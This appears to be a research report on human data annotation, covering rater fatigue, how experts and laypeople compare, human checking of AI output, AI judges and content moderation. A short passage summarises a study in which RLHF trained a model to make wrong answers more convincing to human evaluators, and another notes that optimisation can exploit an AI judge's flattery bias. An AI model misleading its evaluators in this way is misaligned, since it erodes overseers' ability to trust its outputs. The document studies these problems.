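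The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute, kappa was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. The students could not see one another's labels, but those who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been sitting together and talking about it. The gap between labels was also longest in the later batches, which coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of term. It is hard to tell whether the students were tired, busy, less interested, or no longer discussing difficult cases.

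Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also fell from batch to batch when annotators labelled tweets in three Nigerian languages, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. To separate fatigue from changes in the material, a vendor could secretly repeat some early items late in a shift and have experts judge both sets of labels. Randomly assigning some raters an extra break would show whether rest restored their accuracy.

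Some researchers hope to avoid the effects of fatigue by choosing more alert annotators. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) presents a system that ranks annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue before assigning each item. The system reduced labelling errors compared with one that ignored mood and fatigue, and improved the trained models' accuracy by a smaller amount.

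However, the annotators were simulated. Mortágua assumed that fatigue would reduce their performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another, so a system that took fatigue into account was likely to do better. The work shows how a vendor might use such information if the assumptions are right. A vendor with real employees would also have to collect data on their mood, and employees who lost work after admitting they were tired would soon stop admitting it.

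### From minutes online to months in an office

These experiments are a poor guide to how much accuracy changes when a company cuts pay or raises quotas. The 20 minutes allowed in *HoT* is less than 1% of a 45-hour week. Online participants can quit when they get tired or bored, so those who remain may seem more resilient than workers who have to finish a shift. An annotator in Nairobi who supports a family on her salary may keep working long after she has stopped concentrating.

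A displaced worker's incentives may also differ from those of the online workers in these experiments. A Mechanical Turk worker who rejects a badly paid task can choose another, while someone in a small Indian city with a single labelling firm may have no other job to take. Fear of losing the job might make her more careful than the experiments suggest, but money worries and exhaustion might make her less careful. The experiments provide almost no evidence about which effect would be stronger after six months.

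Careless participants can also hide a real effect of pay. If 40% of a sample clicked at random regardless of pay, a gain of 6.5 percentage points among the others would shrink to 3.9 overall, which a small experiment could easily miss. Some of the findings that pay makes no difference may therefore be false negatives. To demonstrate how unreliable Mechanical Turk data can be, Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, asked people on three platforms whether they agreed with contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". However, we can't tell from these data how common careless clicking was when researchers ran the older experiments.

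## Comparisons of expert and non-expert judgement

A former call-centre agent in Manila who compares two chatbot answers about a blood-pressure drug could choose the wrong one because she lacks subject knowledge, such as the safe dose. She may also not know the rating rules, such as a rule that an answer without a safety warning must be rated lower. Or she may lack local knowledge, such as the name that a user in Nairobi uses for the drug. A vendor can teach its rules in days or weeks, but pharmacology takes years to learn, and written instructions cannot cover all of a city's slang.

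### Tasks that need no specialist

*Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) reviews early examples of non-experts matching experts on simple language tasks. In Phrase Detectives, a website that taught volunteers to annotate text, two experts agreed with each other 94% of the time and with non-experts 93% of the time. When people labelled the emotions in a text, the combined answers of four non-experts were about as good as an expert's.

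Good task design can remove the need for legal training. *Calpric* (2020) broke privacy policies into simple questions and gave them to ten Mechanical Turk workers and ten law students. It accepted a label when at least eight of the ten people in a group agreed, which happened 81% of the time for the crowdworkers and 83% for the students. The crowdworkers' accepted labels were 98% accurate, and the students' were 99% accurate. The students earned $31 an hour, and each of their accepted labels cost about nine times as much as one from the crowdworkers. However, these accuracy figures exclude the questions on which fewer than eight people agreed, where legal training might have helped most.

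The same approach can work for computer code. In *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments* (2019), workers picked out the part of a programmer's note that summarised what the code did. They needed no programming knowledge because they only had to ignore unrelated text. Checking whether the code did what the note described would have required a programmer.

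Careful reading is also a skill. *LongEval* (2023) tested whether people could detect errors planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers with good records were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.15 among the crowdworkers and 0.71 among the freelancers. The freelancers may have been more motivated as well as more skilled. A former call-centre agent who spent years summarising customers' complaints might do as well, but the study did not test anyone like that.

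### How a wrong answer wins

Missing subject knowledge is harder to work around. In an example from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is to drain the air through a tube between the ribs. An AI model replied that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

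Suppose a rater without medical training has to choose between these answers. Lung reduction surgery treats emphysema, a lung disease with a similar name, so the AI answer sounds plausible, and reading more carefully would not help the rater. The AI answer is also short and cautious, while the doctor's is longer and uses words such as "pneumothorax". If 70% of such raters chose the AI answer, a majority vote of five would choose it 84% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices would score it about 0.85 higher than the correct answer.

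Shekar and colleagues showed 96 members of the public a selection of medical answers, one at a time and without identifying the source. Four physicians had already judged the accuracy of the AI answers.

| Answer | Called valid | Trust, out of 5 | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| Inaccurate AI | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how comparisons would turn out. If a rater picks the answer she thinks is valid, and flips a coin when she thinks both are valid or neither is, the accurate AI answer would beat the inaccurate one only 54% of the time. With enough labels, a reward model could still learn to prefer accuracy on average, but it would also learn the wrong preference from questions like the one about emphysema.

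The study may exaggerate the public's mistakes. The "inaccurate" group included answers that most physicians had marked "maybe", and the physicians knew that an AI had written them. In a further test, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers below doctors' answers, while those who did not rated the two about equally. The study also used GPT-3, which is now very old.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least harmful, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. But the physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness, whereas the laypeople scored trust, ease of understanding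 and how easily they could act on the advice. The physicians also reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings of any model, so raters may now meet fewer blatant errors than in Shekar and colleagues' study.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran a test much closer to real preference work in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Ten dietitians compared 25 pairs of AI answers about nutrition, and ten clinical psychologists compared 25 pairs about mental health. For each field, ten laypeople and GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

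| Field | Experts with each other | GPT-4 with experts | GPT-4 with laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 75% | 64% | 80% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 80% |

Szymanski and colleagues did not report how often laypeople agreed with the experts. For nutrition, the rates they did report imply agreement between 44% and 84%, depending on how much the two groups' disagreements with GPT-4 overlapped. At 84%, laypeople would have agreed with the dietitians as often as other dietitians did, but at 44% they would have agreed less often than if they had guessed.

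The experts' explanations show what a layperson might miss. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. Some of this knowledge is easy to teach. A scoring guide could include a rule to reject any diagnosis based on a few symptoms, and a former clerk could apply it without a psychology degree. But it would be much harder to write rules covering every false claim about carbohydrates.

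### Law and programming

Laypeople can share a mistaken view of the law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes a study that asked laypeople and legal professionals the same questions about contracts. The laypeople considered hidden fees unfair but still thought customers had to pay them, while the professionals were more sceptical that customers had to pay. Raters with the lay view might reward a chatbot for telling a customer to pay a fee that he could challenge. Most of the AI models tested in the paper gave answers closer to the laypeople's, so these raters might also see few answers that contradicted their view.

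In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), laypeople were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI model than on advice from lawyers when they did not know the source. This is evidence that AI advice is persuasive, but not that people chose badly, because the AI advice may have been clearer or just as sound.

Polished legal writing can mislead experts too, at least briefly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test, based on a Polish public procurement exam, in which AI-written judgments sometimes cited laws that did not exist. The judgments first struck the expert jury as valid. Lawyers can look up a citation and know what the law should say. A non-expert could also check that the law exists, but might not notice that it is irrelevant to the case.

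*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a study in which two groups judged a model's output from before and after RLHF. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience judged programs, and 35 other people, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged answers to questions about a text. RLHF made both groups approve the output more often, although it was no more likely to be correct. Both groups also approved incorrect output more often. Basic competence is therefore not always enough, because optimisation can make errors harder to spot. Displaced software testers might do better than these students, especially if they could run the programs.

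### What training and reference material can do

*MAUD* (2023), a dataset of merger agreements, shows how much training specialist labelling can require. Volunteer law students received 70 to 100 hours of training, including lectures by experienced lawyers and several quizzes. They then worked in teams of three and referred disputed cases to a lawyer. The lawyers who reviewed their work said they agreed with about 80% of it.

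That percentage is an estimate from memory, because the project did not keep the records needed to calculate agreement. The project also had no untrained group, so the benefit of the training is unknown. Although the trainees were already studying law, lawyers still had to correct about a fifth of their annotations. Paying a trainee $1.20 an hour for 100 hours would cost only $120, so the lawyers' time would probably be the main expense.

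Raters can also disagree with experts because the two groups apply different rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers labelled texts that researchers' own coders had already labelled. The crowdworkers agreed with those coders less often than the coders agreed with one another, even on tasks where the coders were very consistent. The coders may have had more practice with the instructions. To test displaced workers fairly, researchers would need to give them the same practice before attributing any remaining gap to a lack of expertise.

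A detailed guide works well when it breaks a problem into steps that raters can check. For *EngTrace* (2025), 15 engineering experts marked AI solutions step by step, each in their own branch of engineering. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on individual steps and 0.97 on final answers. With a reliable answer key, untrained workers could probably check the final answers and leave the reasoning to engineers. Because all the raters were experts, these scores do not show that untrained workers could do the whole job.

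Reference material helps only if raters have time to use it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. The reports answered questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields, and each specialist chose the three they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden check items, and four-fifths of those contained a planted error, such as a false citation or a reversed cause and effect. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the check items correctly, although they knew their full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

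Checking one such claim can take hours. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI agents supplied evidence and the specialists decided whether it was better than the existing justification. They saw better evidence and also had several chances to correct mistakes, so it is unclear how much each helped. Huang and colleagues did not test non-experts. A former clerk might be able to compare a quotation with its source, but would struggle to judge whether one experiment had refuted another.

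### How often experts agree

The rate at which experts agree with each other is a fairer standard for non-experts than perfect agreement. If two dietitians agree on 75% of comparisons, a layperson who agrees with each of them on 73% matches them almost as well as another dietitian would.

Psychiatrists can disagree much more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a detailed scoring guide to rate 360 AI answers about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters score every answer identically and close to 0 when their scores barely correspond. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities rated, below the common minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement.

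The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one said they put safety first, another wanted to keep the user engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. Averaging their scores might produce a compromise that none of them would endorse. Replacing non-experts with psychiatrists would therefore make labels on these subjects better informed, but not necessarily more consistent. The study had only three raters, so it cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

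However, low agreement scores can understate how often experts agree. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked the same five medical claims against the same evidence, and their agreement scores stayed low after several revisions of the task. Yet 20 of their 25 verdicts were that no relevant evidence was available, and all five experts gave this verdict on three of the claims. As James warned, kappa can be low when raters nearly always choose the same label, so the experts may have agreed on these verdicts more than their scores suggest.

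Experts also often disagree about AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judge AI-written research proposals. For each question, four researchers scored three proposals, then discussed them in pairs and could revise their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair.

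| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise in agreement from 53% to 68% after discussion, but the first figure covers all judgements and the second covers only the most confident ones. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Among the most confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be due to chance because there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage.

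The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with high confidence. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter method gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs. Everyone involved was an experienced researcher, so the 77% is a standard for judging non-experts and doesn't measure how well they would do. It also applies only to unusually clear cases.

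The researchers might have agreed more if they had been given more time. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, then four to discuss it. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter argued that ten minutes was too short to form a considered opinion. Vendors could make the same mistake if they hire highly qualified raters but hold them to targets meant for clerical work.

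### When the local worker is the expert

A worker in Nairobi may know things about Kenyan posts that a professor in California does not. The Swahili word "madoadoa" means spots or stains, but Kenyan politicians have used it as a coded insult for ethnic outsiders. A Kenyan could recognise a threat in a post that a distant moderator, relying on a translation, might think was about cleaning.

Suppose 100 posts in a queue of 1,000 break the rules, of which 60 are plain threats and 40 use coded language. A distant team catches 90% of the plain threats and none of the coded posts, while a local team catches 90% of both. Neither team removes a harmless post.

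| Team | Harmful posts missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | 46 | 95.4% |
| Local | 10 | 99.0% |

The distant team misses more than four times as many harmful posts, but its overall accuracy is only slightly lower. Its members would also agree with one another about the coded posts, so a majority vote would not correct their mistakes.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that datasets often treat Western norms as universal. One of the papers found that people were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. They may recognise insults that others miss, or be quicker to see hostility in ambiguous remarks. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the writers meant or how the people targeted understood the remarks.

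Few studies have measured how often distant raters misjudge posts from India, Kenya or the Philippines. Evidence from South Africa suggests that local speakers can be consistent without a professional qualification. Abdulmumin and colleagues followed three South African students, who agreed closely on tweets in Setswana, at least at first. But the study had no distant raters to compare them with.

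A vendor that wants local knowledge has to match workers to the material by language, region and experience, not just by country. A Tagalog speaker in Manila may not understand Cebuano slang, and a man may overlook a threat that a woman would recognise. Munir and colleagues describe research in which men's views of street safety did not reflect the risks that women perceived.

Vendors can also discourage people from using that knowledge. According to Munir and colleagues, workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest judgement could cost them money. A Kenyan moderator who removes a coded threat loses accuracy points if a checker in another country has marked it as harmless. She could judge such threats better than the checker, but only if the vendor lets her challenge the answer key.

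### Specialist raters and their pay

In 2025 and 2026, developers recruited doctors, lawyers and engineers to write and judge AI answers. Pay varied greatly by profession and country. An expert cancer doctor can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). Mint described clinical annotators in India whose monthly salaries work out at about Rs 720 to Rs 1,200 an hour for a 48-hour week.

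Rating a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost $70 million at $500 an hour, over 400 times as much as at $1.20 an hour. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use such specialists only where their knowledge changes the ratings. Szymanski and colleagues suggest having AI judges eliminate the weakest models first, then asking experts to assess the rest. But if the AI judges rate models as laypeople do, they could eliminate one that the experts would have preferred.

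Some expert labels cost much less. Shekar and colleagues gave each physician in their original panel a $100 gift card for rating 150 answers, or 67 cents an answer. At two minutes per answer, that is $20 an hour. Szymanski and colleagues paid their experts $75 for 25 comparisons, each with three choices to explain. These payments were for short academic studies and are weak evidence of what a doctor would want for doing the work every day.

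Specialist work in India may remain a small part of the industry. Forecasts quoted by Mint show healthcare's spending on annotation software in India rising from $5.3 million in 2023 to $31.8 million in 2030. Mint called healthcare one of the fastest-growing parts of the market, but its share stays at about 6.5% in these forecasts. The forecasts cover software, not raters' wages, so they are only a rough guide to hiring.

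Few displaced call-centre agents could take the medical jobs. Engineering graduates whom companies such as TCS no longer hire are better placed, because they could check code and calculations after some extra training. Unemployed law graduates might label contracts under a lawyer's supervision, as the students did for *MAUD*. A call-centre agent who speaks a language few other raters know could also be valuable, although clients may still pay her as a generalist.

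Former office workers are also specialists in the jobs they have lost. Someone who spent ten years handling insurance claims can tell whether a chatbot has misread a policy, and a hotel booking agent knows which refund promises will cause trouble. Developers of customer service AI could use that knowledge and pay for it accordingly. But there are too few preference comparison jobs to employ many displaced workers.

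## Experiments on people checking AI output and on AI labels

A clerk who used to write insurance letters might find work checking letters that software has written. She already knows what a misread policy looks like, but she can approve a letter with a click, without looking up the policy as she had to when writing one. If the software is usually right, she may not notice all morning that her attention has slipped.

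Oversight jobs keep varying amounts of the old work. An annotator might correct misplaced boxes that software has drawn around objects in a street scene. A customer service agent might take over complaints that a chatbot can't settle, which is ordinary call-centre work without the easy calls. Another agent might watch twenty automated chats at once and step in when one goes wrong. A doctor or loan officer might have to approve each AI decision before it takes effect. Apart from the agent who takes over complaints, these people mostly look for mistakes in answers the AI has already produced.

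Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of automation* (1983). As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument, automating routine work leaves people with the hardest remaining task, watching for the unexpected, while weakening the skill they need for it. A recently displaced clerk still has that skill, but a beginner hired to check letters may never have gained it by writing them.

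### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 US residents ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. ("Scopes" separate a company's own emissions from those of its electricity and its suppliers.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves so that they could include errors like those language models had made in earlier work. Experts had already established the correct values.

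Beck and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. Some had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a claim, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three claims were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the rest. The task paid £1.95, and half the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four claims were wrong.

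| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

People missed the last kind of error even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. On another table the claim was right, but recognising this required knowing the two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. Overall accuracy was 66% to 68%, while someone who rejected every claim without reading the tables would have scored 57%. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate.

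The bonus made no meaningful difference. A one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the basic pay, and a bonus could not do much to help people apply rules they didn't understand. The first three claims had no clear effect either, which suggests that participants judged each table afresh. But the task took only about ten minutes, too short to show what happens after a month of mostly correct suggestions.

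People rejected fewer claims when they had to type a correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that extra effort discourages people from correcting an AI, and Beck and colleagues stress the same danger in their abstract. However, the requirement also led people to reject fewer correct claims, and accuracy was slightly higher with it (68%) than without it (66%), though this difference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people find and correct errors, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the person who found it.

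Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who liked AI more missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more correct claims. People under 35 missed more errors than older people, women were less accurate than men, and Black participants were less accurate than Asian American participants. The analysis did not adjust for education or experience with company accounts, either of which might explain some of these gaps. A vendor might benefit a little from screening out applicants who are enthusiastic about AI, but applicants would soon learn which answers to give.

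### Trusting a plausible answer

Checking computer code is a more likely job for the engineering graduates whom Indian software firms no longer hire. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

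Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. A vendor therefore could not find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Time was a better guide to whether people fixed the hidden defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, though fixing a defect also takes time. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. Appen's two-minute limit on inactivity could penalise this behaviour.

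A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task where the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. The success rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their results for the first three tasks, although practice could also explain the improvement.

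When labels depend on interpretation, a reviewer can drift towards the AI's choices without making an obvious mistake. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label the themes in recorded community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Workers who saw labels suggested by a language model adopted so many that the mix of labels changed significantly. They also felt more confident, but were no faster. In the main experiment they took 66 to 79 seconds per passage, compared with 54 without suggestions, perhaps because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

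The model then scored better when the researchers tested it against the labels it had influenced. Reviewers who all lean towards the same suggestion will also agree more, so a vendor would see higher model scores and higher agreement even if the labels had become worse. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which errors in corrected machine labels were more systematic than errors in labels people made from scratch. When several annotators correct one model's labels, the model's bias can replace their random errors.

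Professionals may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts doing their own kind of work, and the other studies that used such experts found much weaker evidence of it. This supports hiring former claims clerks to check claims letters, and makes experiments with online workers a poor guide to how those clerks would perform.

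### When errors are rare

As AI systems improve, reviewers have fewer mistakes to find and are more likely to miss each one. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters, and a mock AI drew boxes around what it marked as targets. People did better overall when the boxes were more accurate, but they also accepted a box around the wrong letter more often.

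Psychologists have studied a similar problem in baggage screening and radiology. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which misses quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

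Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together. Although they are experts, radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the later session, where half the cases had it.

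A hypothetical reviewer spends two minutes on each of 1,000 AI-written letters. She catches 80% of errors when 20 letters in 100 are wrong, but only 50% when 1 in 100 is. The last row uses $1.20 an hour, which is typical pay for data work in Kenya.

| | 20 in 100 wrong | 1 in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 200 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 5 |
| Errors left | 40 | 5 |
| Hours of checking | 33 | 33 |
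| Minutes of work per error caught | 12.5 | 400 |
| Wages per error caught | $0.25 | $8 |

Customers are much better off with the second system, which leaves 5 errors instead of 40, but each error caught takes 32 times as much labour. The rarity of errors multiplies the labour by 20, and the reviewer's lower catch rate accounts for the rest. Stopping a wrong insurance payment is well worth $8. At the $500 an hour that an expert cancer doctor can cost, the same check would cost about $3,300 per error.

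A reviewer can also spoil good answers. If she wrongly changes 2% of the correct letters, she introduces 16 errors in the first case, far fewer than the 160 she fixes. In the second case she introduces about 20 and fixes only 5, so her review makes the letters worse overall. When errors are this rare, she has to leave at least 99.5% of correct letters alone to avoid introducing more errors than she fixes. The sceptics in *Bias in the Loop*, who rejected more correct claims, might therefore be good reviewers for an AI that makes many mistakes but bad ones for an AI that makes few.

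Planting known errors, like the check items that vendors already use, can keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a known T to every 250 ordinary ones helped them find more of the real Ts without more false alarms. When there were two possible targets, however, the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. A reviewer who often sees planted typing errors may therefore get better at spotting those but still miss broken rules.

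To bring the error rate up to 20% in the batch of 1,000 letters with 10 errors, a vendor would have to add about 240 letters with planted errors. If this restored the reviewer's 80% catch rate, she would find 8 real errors in 41 hours, or one every 310 minutes. That is faster than the one every 400 minutes she would find without the planted letters, even though almost a fifth of the letters she read would be fake.

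Bonuses for finding rare targets also help, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity affected performance more than reward did. Feedback has mixed effects. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments where people who were repeatedly told they were right to report nothing became less willing to report anything. Without feedback, people sorting ambiguous items sometimes widened the category instead as examples became rare. A moderator who seldom sees a real threat might start treating rude posts as threats. Most of this research used pictures, so the size of either effect is uncertain for someone reading letters.

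### AI feedback instead of people

If people add little by checking an AI's labels, a developer may prefer to use the labels unchecked. For ordinary preference comparisons, this saves a large share of the labelling cost but little money in total. A human comparison that takes six minutes at $1.20 an hour costs 12 cents in wages. An AI judge that reads 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per comparison, at an assumed $3 per million tokens, costs 0.6 cents. For a dataset the size of Llama 2's, the total would be about $8,000 with AI and $168,000 with people. Replacing doctors with AI would save far more, so developers would be most tempted to use AI where expertise is most important.

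Agreement with experts has also been disappointing there. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians less often than the dietitians agreed with one another, though today's models are far more capable. Human non-experts may do no better. A comparison also has to use expert labels made without AI suggestions, or it will repeat the circularity that Schroeder and colleagues found.

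AI labels are cheap to repeat, but repeating them doesn't remove their shared bias. Five people who are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, reach 84% accuracy by majority vote. An AI judge that is right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer stays at 80% however often it is asked. The five people cost 60 cents and the AI less than one cent, so a developer might reasonably accept the lower accuracy. But the AI's errors are biased in a consistent direction, such as towards flattery, and optimisation can exploit them.

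Combining one person with one AI could give more independent judgements. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates the best case for catching safety hazards. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% would together miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4). The AI has to serve as a second check, because a person who sees its answer first no longer judges independently.

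Even then, the person's and the AI's mistakes may be related. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* compared people and AI tools that vetted customers ordering synthetic DNA. Misapplying the criteria accounted for 35% of the human errors and about 40% of the AI errors. The human figure is based on only 17 errors, and the people and the AI tools may have erred on different customers. But if the AI missed 70% of the hazards that the person missed, instead of 40%, the pair would miss 14% of all hazards.

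### Automated moderation

Content moderation has divided work between classifiers and people for years. A classifier scores how likely each post is to break a rule. Using thresholds it has set, the platform might automatically remove posts with very high scores, leave up those with low scores, and send the rest to human reviewers. *QUEST* (2021) describes simulations for choosing these thresholds, which determine how many posts reach each review queue. Reviewers also receive posts that users report (*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, 2020).

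AI's cost advantage in reviewing posts is similar to its advantage in preference labelling. Paying people $1.20 an hour to review a million posts, at one minute each, would cost $20,000. A language model reading 500 tokens per post would cost $1,500 at the price assumed above, though images and video would cost more.

Accuracy is harder to compare because the human labels used as the standard contain mistakes. For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), Google researchers rechecked 500 comments that trained raters had already judged. At most 2% of the comments marked as violations seemed harmless, but 8% of those marked harmless may have broken a rule. A model that correctly flagged that 8% would be scored as wrong. A model trained on the raters' labels might learn to let such comments through. It might do the same with posts containing the Kenyan insult "madoadoa"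 if a distant team had labelled them.

Appeals offer another check. If a platform removes a million posts and restores 20,000 on appeal, at least 2% of its removals were wrong, provided the reversals were justified. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that low participation in appeals cannot make this minimum too high, because wrongly removed posts that nobody appealed would only add to it. Low participation also means that a low reversal rate is not evidence of good moderation. Mistakes in the second review can affect the estimate, and its reviewers may miss the same errors as the first system. Appeals against removals also do not measure how many harmful posts stayed up.

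### Only the hard cases

In mixed systems, people no longer handle the easy items. Suppose 800 of 1,000 posts are easy, and a moderator takes 20 seconds on each with 98% accuracy. The other 200 are hard and take 90 seconds each, with 75% accuracy.

| | People review everything | People review hard posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Posts per hour | 106 | 40 |
| Moderators' accuracy | 93% | 75% |

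The software handles 80% of the posts, but those posts took only 47% of the labour. A moderator working as carefully as before now looks slower and less accurate, and would miss a quota or accuracy target set for the old mix of posts. On a piece rate, she would earn 62% less unless the vendor paid about 2.6 times as much per post. New recruits would also lose the easy cases they could have learned the rules from.

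In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sought more help from automation on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, which could hurt their performance when the automation was unreliable. A platform that sends difficult posts to a person because its classifier has low confidence should probably hide the classifier's prediction until the person has made a decision.

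Filtering can make the work more distressing too. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) reports that very few videos in a large platform's ordinary traffic broke the rules, compared with 13% to 20% of those its software had marked. If ten moderators each review 800 videos a day and 1% are harmful, each moderator sees eight harmful videos. If software narrows the 8,000 videos to 500, including all 80 harmful ones, one moderator can do the job, but she sees all 80. She will probably catch more of them because they are no longer rare. If the software automatically removed the worst half of the harmful videos, she would still see 40, five times as many as each moderator saw before.

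This need not increase total harm, since nine people are no longer exposed. But those nine have lost the job, and the tenth needs shorter shifts or higher pay. The platform also has to show people a random sample of the posts its classifier scored with high confidence. Otherwise, a coded threat confidently scored as harmless will reach a Kenyan moderator who could recognise it only if a user reports it.

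### How long the checking lasts

Some oversight jobs come with a plan to reduce them. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Adults scan their faces with a phone and answer questions, and the system chooses from a set of approved topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne.

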